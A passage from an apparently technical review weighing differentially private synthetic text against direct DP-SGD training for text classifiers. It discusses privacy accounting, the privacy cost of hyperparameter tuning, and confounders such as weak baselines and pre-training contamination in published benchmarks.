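The noisy counts have μ = 0.1. Fine-tuning at ε = 5.94 corresponds to μ of roughly 1.16 if treated as a single Gaussian step, and the two steps combine to μ = 1.164. Ganev and colleagues extend this accounting to pipelines that mix different kinds of private steps, such as ACTG's private table and fine-tuning, so that these pipelines need less noise for the same guarantee.

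Yu, Kairouz and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the selected requests and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of a baseline. The chatbot won 67.8 per cent of comparisons, against 62.7 per cent without resampling and 68.9 per cent with the real requests and no DP. Increasing the selected set from 180,000 to 300,000 requests gave a win rate of 68.1 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

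These results concern chatbots, and resampling may help a classifier less. A classifier also needs the right texts within each label, so the company would have to cluster each class separately. If it split its 3,000 billing disputes into 1,000 clusters, each would hold about three, which is far below the noise. With 30 clusters, each would hold about 100, which is enough to be useful.

### The privacy cost of tuning a directly trained classifier

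Direct DP training needs careful tuning, and each trial trains on the real messages. Even if the company releases only the best model, the choice of settings can reveal information about those messages. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) illustrates this with a simple classifier trained without DP on 40 data points. Without outliers, raising one setting only reduced accuracy, but adding eight outliers moved that setting's best value to about 8. Anyone who knew the chosen value could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data.

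Training every candidate with DP limits this leak. But if the company makes a fixed number of runs, m, each with a guarantee of ε, and keeps the best, the overall guarantee can be as weak as mε. Kurakin and colleagues tried about 28 settings for each classifier. At ε = 1 per run, the simple bound for 28 runs is ε = 28.

Papernot and Steinke get a much better bound by making the number of runs random. If an observer knows that the company made exactly 28 runs, a poor best score is strong evidence about the data, because all 28 runs must have gone badly. If the number is random, a poor best score reveals less, because the company may have made only one or two runs. When δ = 0, the total privacy loss is 3ε if the number is drawn from a geometric distribution and 2ε if it is drawn from a logarithmic one, regardless of the average number of runs. For training with Gaussian noise, the total privacy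 loss rises slowly with that average.

The drawback is that the most likely number of runs is one under both distributions, so the company may end up with a single randomly chosen setting. Papernot and Steinke also acknowledge that doubling or tripling ε could be prohibitive. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that at most doubles the original budget and can also choose ε. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) avoids repeated runs by adjusting the learning rate during a single run, with about 99 per cent of the budget for gradients and 1 per cent for noisy measurements of the loss.

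Papernot and Steinke note that practitioners often ignore the privacy loss from tuning. A published ε for direct training may therefore cover only the final run.

### Tuning on synthetic validation data

With a synthetic corpus, the company can set aside part of it for validation and try thousands of settings without further privacy loss. This works only if settings that do well on synthetic text also do well on real text.

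Kurakin and colleagues tested this on film reviews by varying the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. They ranked the trials by accuracy on synthetic validation data and again by accuracy on real test data. The table compares the two rankings for classifiers trained on text from the LoRA generator. Spearman's correlation covers all the trials and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The overlap score also has a maximum of 1, but 85 per cent of its weight is on the top quarter of the rankings.

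| Validation data | BERT, all trials | BERT, top trials | Convolutional network, all trials | Convolutional network, top trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The correlations over all trials probably make the method look better than it is. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, so many trials must have failed completely, and almost any validation set can separate those from the rest. Agreement is much weaker among BERT's best trials.

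This weakness did little harm. At ε = 1, the top quarter of BERT trials averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy on real reviews with no measurable spread, so it hardly mattered which of them the company chose. The choice matters more when the corpus is poor. Accuracy among the top trials had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the convolutional network trained on text from the fully fine-tuned generator at ε = 3.

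To estimate accuracy on real messages, the company needs real test messages that it has kept out of training, because synthetic validation texts share the generator's mistakes. Releasing the result uses little of the privacy budget if the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the number of correct answers, as with the label counts. On 10,000 test messages, this noise shifts the accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Repeating the test after every adjustment would use more of the budget.

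### Tuning the generator

The generator also has settings, and tuning them uses the real messages. Kurakin and colleagues chose theirs with real validation data, and they state that their ε covers a single training run and not the tuning. With the synthetic route, part of the privacy loss from tuning therefore occurs earlier, when the company tunes the generator. The company incurs that loss only once, however many classifiers it trains later, while direct training incurs it for each classifier.

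Skipping this tuning is risky. With full fine-tuning of the generator, a learning rate of 0.003 gave a BERT accuracy of 85.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent at 0.001, and training failed at 0.01. The company could first find good settings on a similar public dataset. It can also divide each text's loss by its number of tokens, which makes the clipping norm easier to choose. Kurakin and colleagues found that the standard values of 1 or 3 then usually work. Without this step, the best clipping norm on Yelp was about 2,000.

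The DP-SGD settings that produce the best synthetic text may not protect privacy best. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that following common tuning advice, such as using larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, can weaken privacy in practical tests even when ε stays the same.

### Perplexity and MAUVE as predictors of accuracy

Training a classifier for every candidate generator is slow, so researchers often use quicker measures of quality. Perplexity measures how well the generator predicts real text it has not trained on. MAUVE turns real and synthetic texts into embeddings, clusters them together, and compares how many texts of each kind fall into each cluster.

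Kurakin and colleagues checked how well each measure ranked synthetic datasets by the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Measure | Spearman's correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| MAUVE, largest embedding model | 0.93 ± 0.10 |
| MAUVE, smaller version of the same model | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| MAUVE, BERT embeddings | 0.84 ± 0.62 |
| Text length | 0.88 ± 0.26 |
| Frequency of word pairs | 0.83 ± 0.09 |
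| Frequency of single words | 0.74 ± 0.11 |

Perplexity is the recommended measure when it is available, because it needs no generated text. MAUVE also works for methods that leave the model unchanged, but its score depends on the embedding model and the sample size. Both measures use real text, so choosing a generator with them uses some of the privacy budget.

Neither MAUVE nor perplexity is reliable enough to replace a trained classifier. MAUVE doesn't use labels, so a generator that ignored its prompts could still score well. The same fault barely changes perplexity, because a label accounts for so little of the loss on a long message. In the EPSVec results on film reviews, MAUVE rose sharply while accuracy fell slightly. For resampling, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues matched cluster counts and then measured the result with MAUVE, which also compares cluster counts. The rise from 0.912 to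 0.975 was therefore partly a product of the method, and the chatbot comparisons are better evidence.

Contamination can also raise the MAUVE score. Across their datasets, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between MAUVE and a dataset's estimated overlap with the generator's pre-training data.

### Training on synthetic text, then on real messages

The company could also combine the two routes by training BERT without noise on the synthetic corpus, then continuing with DP-SGD on the real messages. The first stage would give the new output layer good starting weights, and the second could correct mistakes that came from the generator.

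Both stages use the real messages, so they have to share the privacy budget. By the formula for μ, splitting it equally requires about 1.4 times as much noise in each stage. Giving the generator a tenth of μ² raises the noise in the classifier's training by only 5 per cent but more than triples the noise in the generator's. The company could instead train the generator on half the messages and the classifier on the other half, so that each stage could use the full ε. But at the same batch size and number of steps, halving the data roughly doubles the noise, so sharing the budget is usually better.

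Kurakin and colleagues proposed this combination but left it for future work. Sha and colleagues also used both kinds of data, but their method is only indirect evidence for the combination because they used the synthetic text mainly to select which layers to train.

The combination is also less convenient than synthetic data alone, because every new classifier needs its own private second stage, and tuning that stage uses more of the privacy budget. It is therefore best to test on a similar public dataset whether the second stage improves accuracy enough to justify its share of the budget.

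## Accuracy of the two routes on standard benchmarks

Few papers compare the two routes using the same kind of classifier, the same real records and the same ε. In the most careful comparisons, which use a pre-trained classifier such as BERT, the two routes' accuracies are within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. Larger gaps favour synthetic data and appear when there are few real records, the classifier has no pre-training, or the researchers barely tuned the direct DP-SGD baseline.

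The table lists accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of the same classifier trained on the real records without DP. Mattern et al. and Kurakin et al. used BERT as the classifier, and the others used RoBERTa-base.

| Study | Task (number of classes) | Real records | ε | Direct | Synthetic | Real, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues | IMDb sentiment (2) | 5,000 | 3 | 83.6 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
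| Mattern and colleagues | Amazon sentiment (2) | 3,000 | 3 | 79.5 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| Mattern and colleagues | Amazon product type (2) | 3,000 | 3 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Yue and colleagues | Yelp stars (5) | 1.9 million | 4 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 73.3 |
| Yue and colleagues | Yelp business type (10) | 1.9 million | 4 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | IMDb sentiment (2) | 22,500 | 1 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
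| Kurakin and colleagues | Yelp sentiment (2) | 504,000 | 1 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | AG News topic (4) | 108,000 | 1 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 93.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | Yelp stars (5) | 1.9 million | 4 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | Yelp business type (10) | 1.9 million | 4 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | Paper rating (5) | 8,396 | 4 | 32.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
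| Xie and colleagues | Paper research area (12) | 8,396 | 4 | 30.5 | 43.5 | 65.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | Yelp stars (5) | 1.9 million | 4 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Paper rating (5) | 8,396 | 4 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 50.8 |

The generators differ too. Mattern's group used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, Yue's group used GPT-2 Large, and Kurakin's group used LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model. The figures from Xie's group are for private evolution with GPT-3.5, and the figures from Tan's group are for CTCL's small generator.

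Synthetic data has the higher figure in 11 of the 14 rows, but that count is misleading because six of the 11 rely on direct baselines from a single paper, and those baselines look weak.

### Film reviews and the strength of the baseline

Synthetic data showed its largest early advantage in 2022, when Mattern and colleagues found that classifiers trained on it scored 5.5 points higher on film reviews and 9 points higher on product reviews than those trained directly with DP-SGD. They asked whether one should always generate private data first instead of training classifiers with DP-SGD. A year later, Kurakin and colleagues compared both routes on the same collection of film reviews, also using BERT. The results of the two studies at ε = 3 are as follows.

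| IMDb, BERT, ε = 3 | Mattern's group, 5,000 reviews | Kurakin's group, 22,500 reviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83.6 | 89.7 | +6.1 |
| Synthetic | 89.1 | 90.6 | +1.5 |
| Real data, no DP | 90.9 | 93.7 | +2.8 |
| Lead of synthetic data | 5.5 | 0.9 | −4.6 |

Most of the lead disappeared because the direct classifier improved. Kurakin's group had 4.5 times as many real reviews, which lowers the noise needed for the same ε. They also searched over learning rates, weight decay and clipping norms for the direct classifier, whereas Mattern's group used educated guesses. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from more records and how much from better tuning. A company with 5,000 messages might therefore still gain a sizeable advantage from synthetic data, but probably less than 5.5 points if it tunes the direct classifier well.

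The private reviews seem to have contributed little to the synthetic result. When Mattern's group fine-tuned the generator on only 50 film reviews at ε = 3, BERT trained on the generator's output reached 88.3 per cent accuracy, averaged over three random choices of the 50. This was higher than direct training on 5,000 reviews achieved, and less than a percentage point below the synthetic result with all 5,000.

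Contamination may also have helped. Kurakin and colleagues found 136 distinct IMDb reviews, about 0.3 per cent of the benchmark's 50,000 labelled reviews, in a public partial reconstruction of GPT-2's pre-training data. The overlap with the original pre-training data is unknown. Sun and colleagues have since tested the effect of such overlap by privately fine-tuning 303 generators at ε = 4 on sentences from cancer research and varying the share of those sentences that the base model had already seen. The downstream classifiers' rescaled F1 was between 1.3 and 3.4 points higher when the base model had seen all of the sentences than when it had seen none. If film and product reviews behave similarly, contamination could explain part of the 2022 result but not all of it.

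### Yelp stars with 1.9 million reviews

Three groups have predicted Yelp stars from the same 1.9 million reviews with RoBERTa-base, which makes it possible to check one baseline against another.

In 2022, Yue and colleagues got 70.1 per cent accuracy from direct training at ε = 4 and 69.4 per cent from training on 100,000 synthetic reviews. They tested on 5,000 reviews, so chance could easily shift the difference by a percentage point. The gap for business type is equally small, so the two routes were about equally accurate on this dataset.

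They also trained a classifier directly on a sample of 100,000 real reviews, which reached 66.9 per cent accuracy on stars and 75.5 per cent on business type. They concluded that synthetic data makes better classifiers than direct private training on the same amount of real data. But the comparison is unequal, because the generator had learned from all 1.9 million reviews, while the direct classifier trained on about a nineteenth of them and needed more noise for the same ε. The result shows that the final classifier can train on a much smaller corpus, which saves computing at that stage, but not that synthetic reviews are better than real ones.

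Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 and got much worse results from direct training:

| Direct training, ε = 4 | Stars, no DP | Stars, DP | Loss | Type, no DP | Type, DP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's group | 73.3 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 1.1 |
| Xie's group | 76.0 | 67.5 | 8.5 | 81.6 | 72.8 | 8.8 |

Xie's group let the classifier read up to 512 tokens of each review, compared with 128 in the earlier work. This probably explains their higher accuracy without DP, but not why their private classifier did worse. Their settings are a more likely cause. They used one clipping norm and one learning rate, 0.00003, the same rate they used without DP. Another sign of a weak baseline is that accuracy on star ratings rose only from 66.8 per cent at ε = 1 to 67.5 at ε = 4, but was 76.0 without DP.

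The group said explicitly that direct training was not a competitor to their method, since they wanted a dataset and not just one classifier. Their direct-training results become a problem when others reuse them. Tan and colleagues, whose 2025 results appear to be the newest to compare both routes on classification, report exactly the same direct-training figures at every ε, so their paper adds new evidence about synthetic data but none about direct training.

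Synthetic data does not beat the 70.1 per cent from Yue's group on this task. The best synthetic result at ε = 4 across all three papers is 69.4 per cent, reached with both GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL.

### Paper reviews and a baseline that learned nothing

The biggest gaps in the main table are for reviews of machine-learning papers. Direct training scored 32.0 per cent on ratings and 30.5 per cent on research areas because, according to Xie and colleagues, the classifier gave every review the most common label.

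With only 8,396 training reviews, this task is harder for DP-SGD than Yelp, but the set-up made failure likely. The group used batches of 128, a clipping norm of 1 and, again, the learning rate from ordinary training. With σ = 1, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base at that batch size adds a noise vector of length about 87 to a signal of length at most 1. Sha and colleagues' results with 1,024 records show that small private datasets do not always cause such a collapse.

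CTCL's synthetic data reaches 46.5 per cent on ratings, only about four points below training on the real reviews without DP. However, GPT-3.5's candidates already beat this direct baseline by ten points on ratings before any voting, so most of the apparent win there is weak evidence about either private method. The win on research areas is more informative because voting contributed much more to it.

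The privacy guarantees also differ slightly, since direct training protects the labels and the private evolution of Xie's group does not.

### The best-matched comparison

The paper by Kurakin and colleagues is still the best source for a company that has a reasonable amount of data. They removed the benchmark texts from the generator's pre-training data, tuned both routes and tested three values of ε. The main text describes all three tasks as two-class sentiment, but the appendix shows that the AG News task was to sort news articles by title into four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The results fit the appendix, because some of the weaker classifiers scored about 45 per cent on AG News, which would be worse than guessing between two equal classes.

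The next table gives the accuracy from training on the LoRA generator's synthetic data minus the accuracy from training on real data, in percentage points. A negative number means that training on real data did better. The convolutional network is the small classifier without pre-training.

| Classifier and task | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −2.1 |
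| BERT, Yelp | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| BERT, AG News | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Convolutional network, IMDb | +18.3 | +12.6 | +9.5 | −1.1 |
| Convolutional network, Yelp | +3.6 | +2.7 | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Convolutional network, AG News | +5.9 | +3.1 | +1.7 | −2.8 |

Without DP, training on real data gives higher accuracy in every row, and synthetic data compares best with it at ε = 1. On IMDb, adding DP noise at ε = 1 lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.7 to 88.6 per cent with direct training, but only from 91.6 to 90.0 per cent with synthetic data. Synthetic data gives lower accuracy without DP because the generator misses some of what is in the real reviews. On IMDb and Yelp, direct training should become more accurate than synthetic data at some ε above 10. On AG News it is already more accurate at ε = 1, though the difference is too small to matter on 7,600 test articles.

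The 2022 results for film reviews show the same pattern. As ε rose from 3 to 8, the accuracy of direct training improved from 83.6 to 86.7 per cent while that of synthetic data stayed at 89.1 per cent, so synthetic data's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 2.4. A company that needs strong privacy therefore has more reason to try synthetic data than one that can accept ε = 8.

In the comparisons with a sound baseline and a pre-trained classifier, synthetic data beats direct training only on two-class sentiment. Direct training is slightly ahead on news topics, star ratings and business types. Synthetic text may preserve broad distinctions, such as positive versus negative, better than finer ones. But these comparisons cover only a handful of tasks, and Kurakin's group used a far larger generator than Yue's, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

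### How much the generator's settings matter

The synthetic route's small leads for BERT depend on how the generator is tuned. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the synthetic route at ε = 1 scored 9.5 points below direct training on IMDb, 10.2 below on Yelp and 24.1 below on AG News. With prompt tuning, it nearly matched direct training on IMDb and Yelp but scored 5.9 points lower on AG News.

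Even when the generator is fine-tuned with LoRA, the more accurate route can depend on the LoRA settings. Kurakin and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks and in different layers. On IMDb at ε = 1, with LoRA in all layers, BERT trained on the synthetic data reached 85.4 per cent accuracy at rank 1 and 90.0 per cent at rank 8, compared with 88.6 per cent for direct training. They recommend rank 8 in all layers as the default. On AG News that default gave 88.5 per cent, about a point below the 89.4 per cent in their main results. On a similar task, a company that uses the default without further tuning should expect synthetic data to trail direct training by slightly more than the main results show.

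The direct classifier could probably have been stronger too. It used a newly initialised output layer on BERT, and the researchers stopped training once validation accuracy no longer rose. Li and colleagues gained almost six points on short film reviews by switching to the fill-in-the-blank format. BERT may not gain as much on full-length reviews, but a quarter of that gain would erase the 1.4-point lead on IMDb.

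### Variation between runs

The spreads that Kurakin and colleagues report probably understate the uncertainty. For BERT with direct training or the LoRA generator, they are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, small enough to make a lead of 1.2 or 1.4 points look secure. But with the prompt-tuned generator on Yelp, accuracy was 94.1 per cent at ε = 1, 93.5 at ε = 3 and 94.1 again at ε = 10, each with a spread of 0.1. Loosening the privacy guarantee should not make the corpus worse, so the dip of 0.6 points suggests that the spreads leave out variation from one trained generator to the next.

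Xie and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs per classifier, and their figures show a similar irregularity. With synthetic text from GPT-2 Large, accuracy on Yelp stars was 68.7 per cent at ε = 4, 69.8 at ε = 2 and 68.7 at ε = 1. Differences of less than a point between the two routes are therefore best treated as ties.

Classifiers trained on synthetic data were more accurate on IMDb and Yelp at all three values of ε, each with its own privately trained generator, so these leads are more convincing than any single result in the table. They are still modest, since a lead of 1.4 points means 140 more correct labels on 10,000 real messages.

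These benchmarks also leave little room for one method to outperform the other, since modern models nearly solve many of them without task-specific training. Liu and colleagues argue that on a useful test, accuracy should rise from a model without such training, to one trained on DP synthetic data, to one trained on the real data. They also note that the generator and the downstream model were not of comparable size in seven earlier studies, including those by Kurakin's, Xie's and Tan's groups. In Kurakin's study, the generator had more than 70 times as many parameters as BERT. The head-to-head results therefore compare a small model trained directly with DP-SGD to a small model trained on text from a much larger one.

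### Classifiers without pre-training

The convolutional network was much more accurate when trained on synthetic data than when trained directly. At ε = 1 on IMDb, for example, Kurakin and colleagues' network reached 69.3 per cent with direct training and 87.6 per cent with synthetic reviews. Variation between runs could not plausibly explain an 18-point gap.

The lead at ε = 1 shrinks as the real dataset grows, from 18.3 points with 22,500 film reviews to 5.9 with 108,000 news articles and 3.6 with 504,000 Yelp reviews. Training a network from scratch directly with DP-SGD evidently takes many records before the noise stops dominating.

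This comparison is of little use if the company can run BERT, since directly trained BERT scores 88.6 per cent on the same film reviews. It matters when the classifier has to be very small, for instance to run on a phone, because synthetic data lets the small network score within one percentage point of directly trained BERT at the same ε.

### Next-word prediction

Some newer comparisons of the two routes use next-word prediction instead of classification. This task is harder for synthetic data in one respect, because the corpus has to preserve wording as well as the link between texts and labels. Tan and colleagues still found that, under DP, training on synthetic text gave much higher accuracy than training directly with DP-SGD. They used BERT-small, a 29-million-parameter model, as the predictor and CTCL as the generator. The table shows the percentage of next words that BERT-small predicted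 correctly.

| Text | Real records | Direct, ε = 4 | Synthetic, ε = 4 | Direct, ε = 1 | Synthetic, ε = 1 | Real, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 75,316 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| Requests to chatbots | 180,000 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 9.2 | 20.7 | 31.9 |
| Conversations | 17,940 | 17.7 | 32.6 | 6.7 | 29.3 | 40.1 |

The figures for direct training on medical abstracts also come from Xie and colleagues, who tuned the baseline more thoroughly this time, searching over batch sizes of 1,024 to 4,096, five clipping norms and several learning rates. At ε = 4, direct training beat all of their synthetic corpora, the best of which scored 32.5 per cent. At ε = 1, it scored 30.4 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent for the corpus generated by GPT-3.5.

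Those corpora held 2,000 texts, while Tan's group generated 400,000. With GPT-2 Small as the generator, accuracy at ε = 4 was 29.7 per cent in the first paper and 37.4 per cent in Tan's. At ε = 1, it was about 29 per cent in both. A larger corpus seems to help only if the generator has learned enough to produce useful text.

The other two direct baselines are harder to trust. On both chatbot requests and conversations, BERT-mini, an even smaller model, did better than BERT-small under DP but worse without it. Both models were pre-trained to fill in blanks, so they had to learn left-to-right prediction from noisy gradients, which may be too hard with DP-SGD. A classifier built on BERT doesn't need to learn left-to-right prediction, so these gaps are weak evidence about complaint detection.

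*DP-RFT* also trained BERT-small both ways and varied the number of private records. When both routes used the same number of records, training on synthetic text did better on all four datasets. When direct training could use the full datasets, it did better on medical abstracts and news articles but still did worse on chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts, which have far fewer records. The researchers used batches of 32 and trained only the output layer, so with better settings, direct training could need fewer records to overtake synthetic text.

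## Why synthetic data can beat direct private training

A classifier trained on DP synthetic text can beat one trained directly on the real messages at the same ε. This is surprising because it learns about those messages only through a generator that was trained with noise. The generator may add public knowledge that the direct classifier lacks, or the task may need little information from the private records. The classifier trained on synthetic text may also benefit from having plenty of examples and training on them without noise. It is also possible that the researchers trained the direct classifier badly.

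### The best possible direct method

The synthetic route is itself a DP way to train a classifier, so the best possible DP procedure is at least as accurate. The same is true of DP-SGD on BERT, so either route could be closer to the best achievable accuracy. The best procedure might even be the synthetic route itself, with the company deleting the corpus after training its classifier.

The argument also assumes that every procedure can use the same public resources. If the direct route has to start from BERT while the synthetic route starts from an 8-billion-parameter generator, the maximum does not include the synthetic route, which could then beat every procedure that the maximum does include.

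Ponomareva and colleagues note that producing a synthetic corpus suited to every purpose is harder than training one private model. The benchmarks, however, test the corpus only for training classifiers. A corpus with inaccurate product names, dates and writing style can still be used to train a classifier that distinguishes complaints from praise.

### How much accuracy each route loses to DP

The lead of synthetic data over direct training can be split into parts:

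lead at ε = lead without DP + direct route's loss from DP − synthetic route's loss from DP

The table applies this to published results, in percentage points.

| Study and task | Classifier | ε | Lead without DP | Direct loss | Synthetic loss | Lead at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, product reviews | BERT | 3 | −2.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 | +9.0 |
| Mattern and colleagues, film reviews | BERT | 3 | −1.7 | 7.3 | 0.1 | +5.5 |
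| Kurakin and colleagues, film reviews | BERT | 1 | −2.1 | 5.1 | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, film reviews | Convolutional network | 1 | −1.1 | 20.8 | 1.4 | +18.3 |
| Tan and colleagues, Yelp stars | RoBERTa-base | 4 | −5.5 | 8.5 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, paper ratings | RoBERTa-base | 4 | +3.1 | 18.8 | 7.4 | +14.5 |

In every row except the last, real records were the better training material without DP. Synthetic data moved ahead because DP cost it less.

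Poor direct training inflates the direct loss, most clearly in the last two rows. Xie and colleagues trained the baseline for paper ratings on only 2,000 of the reviews at ε = 1, and it scored 19.8 per cent. Always choosing the most common rating would have scored 32.0 per cent.

The synthetic route's small loss from added noise is harder to interpret. Pre-training may have prepared the generator so well that noisy gradients are enough to adapt it. Or the private records may contribute so little to the synthetic corpus that the noise does little harm. A generator whose output did not depend on the records would lose nothing from the noise.

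### Public knowledge from the generator

If the generator passes on public knowledge, a classifier without pre-training should gain the most from synthetic data. Kurakin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The table shows how many points BERT scored above the convolutional network under each kind of training.

| Task | Real data, no DP | Direct training, ε = 1 | Synthetic data, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
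| Film reviews | 3.6 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| Yelp sentiment | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| News topics | 2.4 | 9.9 | 3.6 |

BERT's advantage is large only when DP-SGD trains the classifier directly. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can be a good way to give simple models public knowledge. They find this notable because people usually assume that public data helps only if it resembles the private data, but the generator had learned from general text.

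But the convolutional network also reached 90.1 per cent when trained on 22,500 real film reviews without DP or any public knowledge, so it could learn the task from that many reviews without noise. Synthetic data gave it both public knowledge and noise-free training, so this contrast cannot separate their effects. BERT also differs from the network in size and design. The comparison did not include a BERT model with random starting weights, which would isolate the effect of pre-training.

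Results without DP are more informative because privacy noise doesn't affect them. Mattern and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only weighted word frequencies. On product reviews, it scored 75.8 per cent after training on 3,000 real reviews and 79.7 per cent after training on 3,000 synthetic ones. The generator evidently supplied something the real reviews lacked, probably a wider range of words for approval or disappointment. The test set had only 1,000 reviews, so chance could explain part of the difference. On film reviews, the same classifier scored three points lower with synthetic text.

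Paper ratings show a similar effect. With 8,396 real reviews and no DP, RoBERTa-base scored 50.8 per cent when trained on the real data and 53.9 when trained on the synthetic corpus from Tan and colleagues. The synthetic corpus was much larger, which may also have helped. On Yelp, with 1.9 million real reviews, training on the synthetic corpus scored 5.5 points lower than training on the real data. Public knowledge seems to help most when the company has few records of its own.

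Private training must also preserve what the generator learned from public data. On news topics at ε = 1, the convolutional network scored only 46.8 per cent when trained on text from the fully fine-tuned generator, but 85.8 per cent when trained on text from the LoRA version.

### A generator no larger than the classifier

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned generators roughly the same size as the RoBERTa-base classifier, which removes most of the difference in scale. At ε = 4 on Yelp stars, classifiers trained on text from BART-base (140 million parameters) reached 66.3 per cent accuracy, and those trained on text from GPT-2 Small reached 68.2 per cent, both below the best direct result of 70.1 per cent. With 1.9 million records and a generator of similar size, synthetic data no longer has a clear advantage.

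On paper ratings, the small generators did much better than direct training, but only when compared with the baseline that had collapsed. Accuracy with BART-base fell from 44.7 per cent at ε = 4 to 42.2 per cent at ε = 2 and 25.7 per cent at ε = 1. CTCL starts from the same small model but avoids this drop, probably partly because of its extra public training. That training used descriptions written by a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, so it too brought in outside knowledge.

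Hu and colleagues also used Gemini to describe the private texts. Liu and colleagues point out that this adds another confounder on top of the usual mismatch between a strong generator and a weak classifier.

### How little the private records may contribute

A public model can already write praise and criticism of films, so private fine-tuning may only need to adapt it to the typical length, tone and subjects of the reviews. The strongest evidence is that Mattern and colleagues reached 82.8 per cent accuracy with a generator fine-tuned on 25 film reviews at ε = 3. Without DP, those 25 reviews gave 86.5 per cent, and 5,000 reviews gave only 89.2. For telling book reviews from electronics reviews, a generator fine-tuned on 25 examples at ε = 3 gave 98.6 per cent, whereas direct training on 3,000 examples gave 95.2.

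The privacy guarantee for 25 reviews is weaker than ε = 3 suggests, because Mattern and colleagues set δ to 1/(2N), which is 0.02 here. A conventional δ would have required more noise.

Mattern and colleagues do not report a control with zero reviews, which would give the same prompts to GPT-2 without fine-tuning it and train BERT on the output. If that control had scored 82 per cent, the 25 private reviews would have contributed almost nothing.

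Xie and colleagues ran a control of this kind, using the candidates GPT-3.5 generated before any voting. The table compares it with direct training and with private evolution, both at ε = 1. The last row shows next-word prediction by BERT-small, and the others show classification by RoBERTa-base.

| Task | Direct training | GPT-3.5 text, no private records | GPT-3.5 text after private voting | Real data, no DP |
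|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp stars | 66.8 | 62.3 | 66.8 | 76.0 |
| Yelp business type | 71.8 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Paper rating | 32.0 | 42.0 | 43.1 | 50.8 |
| Paper research area | 30.5 | 34.4 | 41.9 | 65.1 |
| Medical abstracts | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 47.6 |

On four of the five tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic text written without any private records beat direct private training. Private voting then added only about one point or less on three of those four, so most of the apparent advantage of private synthetic data on those three tasks was available without private data. Voting added much more on the other two tasks, research areas and Yelp stars.

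A control that uses no private data can also outperform a poor direct classifier yet do worse than a good one. In classifying business types, models trained on either GPT-3.5 corpus score below the 76.4 per cent that Yue and colleagues got from direct training at ε = 4.

This control is also not entirely free of private information. The prompts contained the labels, and the prompt for paper reviews also specified a summary, then strengths and weaknesses, then a closing summary. Tan and colleagues object that such prompts require detailed knowledge of the private domain. If an engineer writes the prompt after reading the company's messages, some private information enters the corpus without being covered by the privacy accounting.

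### Training without noise on plentiful text

The two routes differ in which model has to learn from noisy gradients: the text generator in the synthetic route, or the classifier in direct training. People sometimes describe the advantage of the synthetic route as adding noise only once, but direct training of a single classifier also spends its privacy budget only once.

Synthetic data can help because the generator's private training task closely resembles its pre-training. The generator still predicts the next word, so it needs no new layers. BERT needs a new output layer, which must learn from noisy gradients in direct private training but can learn from noise-free gradients on a synthetic corpus. A direct baseline in Li and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank format, which needs no new layer, would show how much of synthetic data's advantage comes from avoiding this problem.

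The convolutional network gains more from training without noise than from having more text. On film reviews at ε = 1, a synthetic corpus no larger than the real dataset put the network nearly 14 points ahead of direct private training, and extra synthetic text added at most 2.6 more points.

BERT scored 1.4 points below direct training when trained on one synthetic review per real one, but matched it when trained on six per real one. But extra text cannot explain the early advantages that Mattern and colleagues found for synthetic data, because they generated only as many reviews as they had real ones.

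### Asking the public model to classify

Another control is zero-shot classification, in which the public model labels the test messages from a prompt alone. If this works well, neither private method can improve on it much, although the company may still want a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

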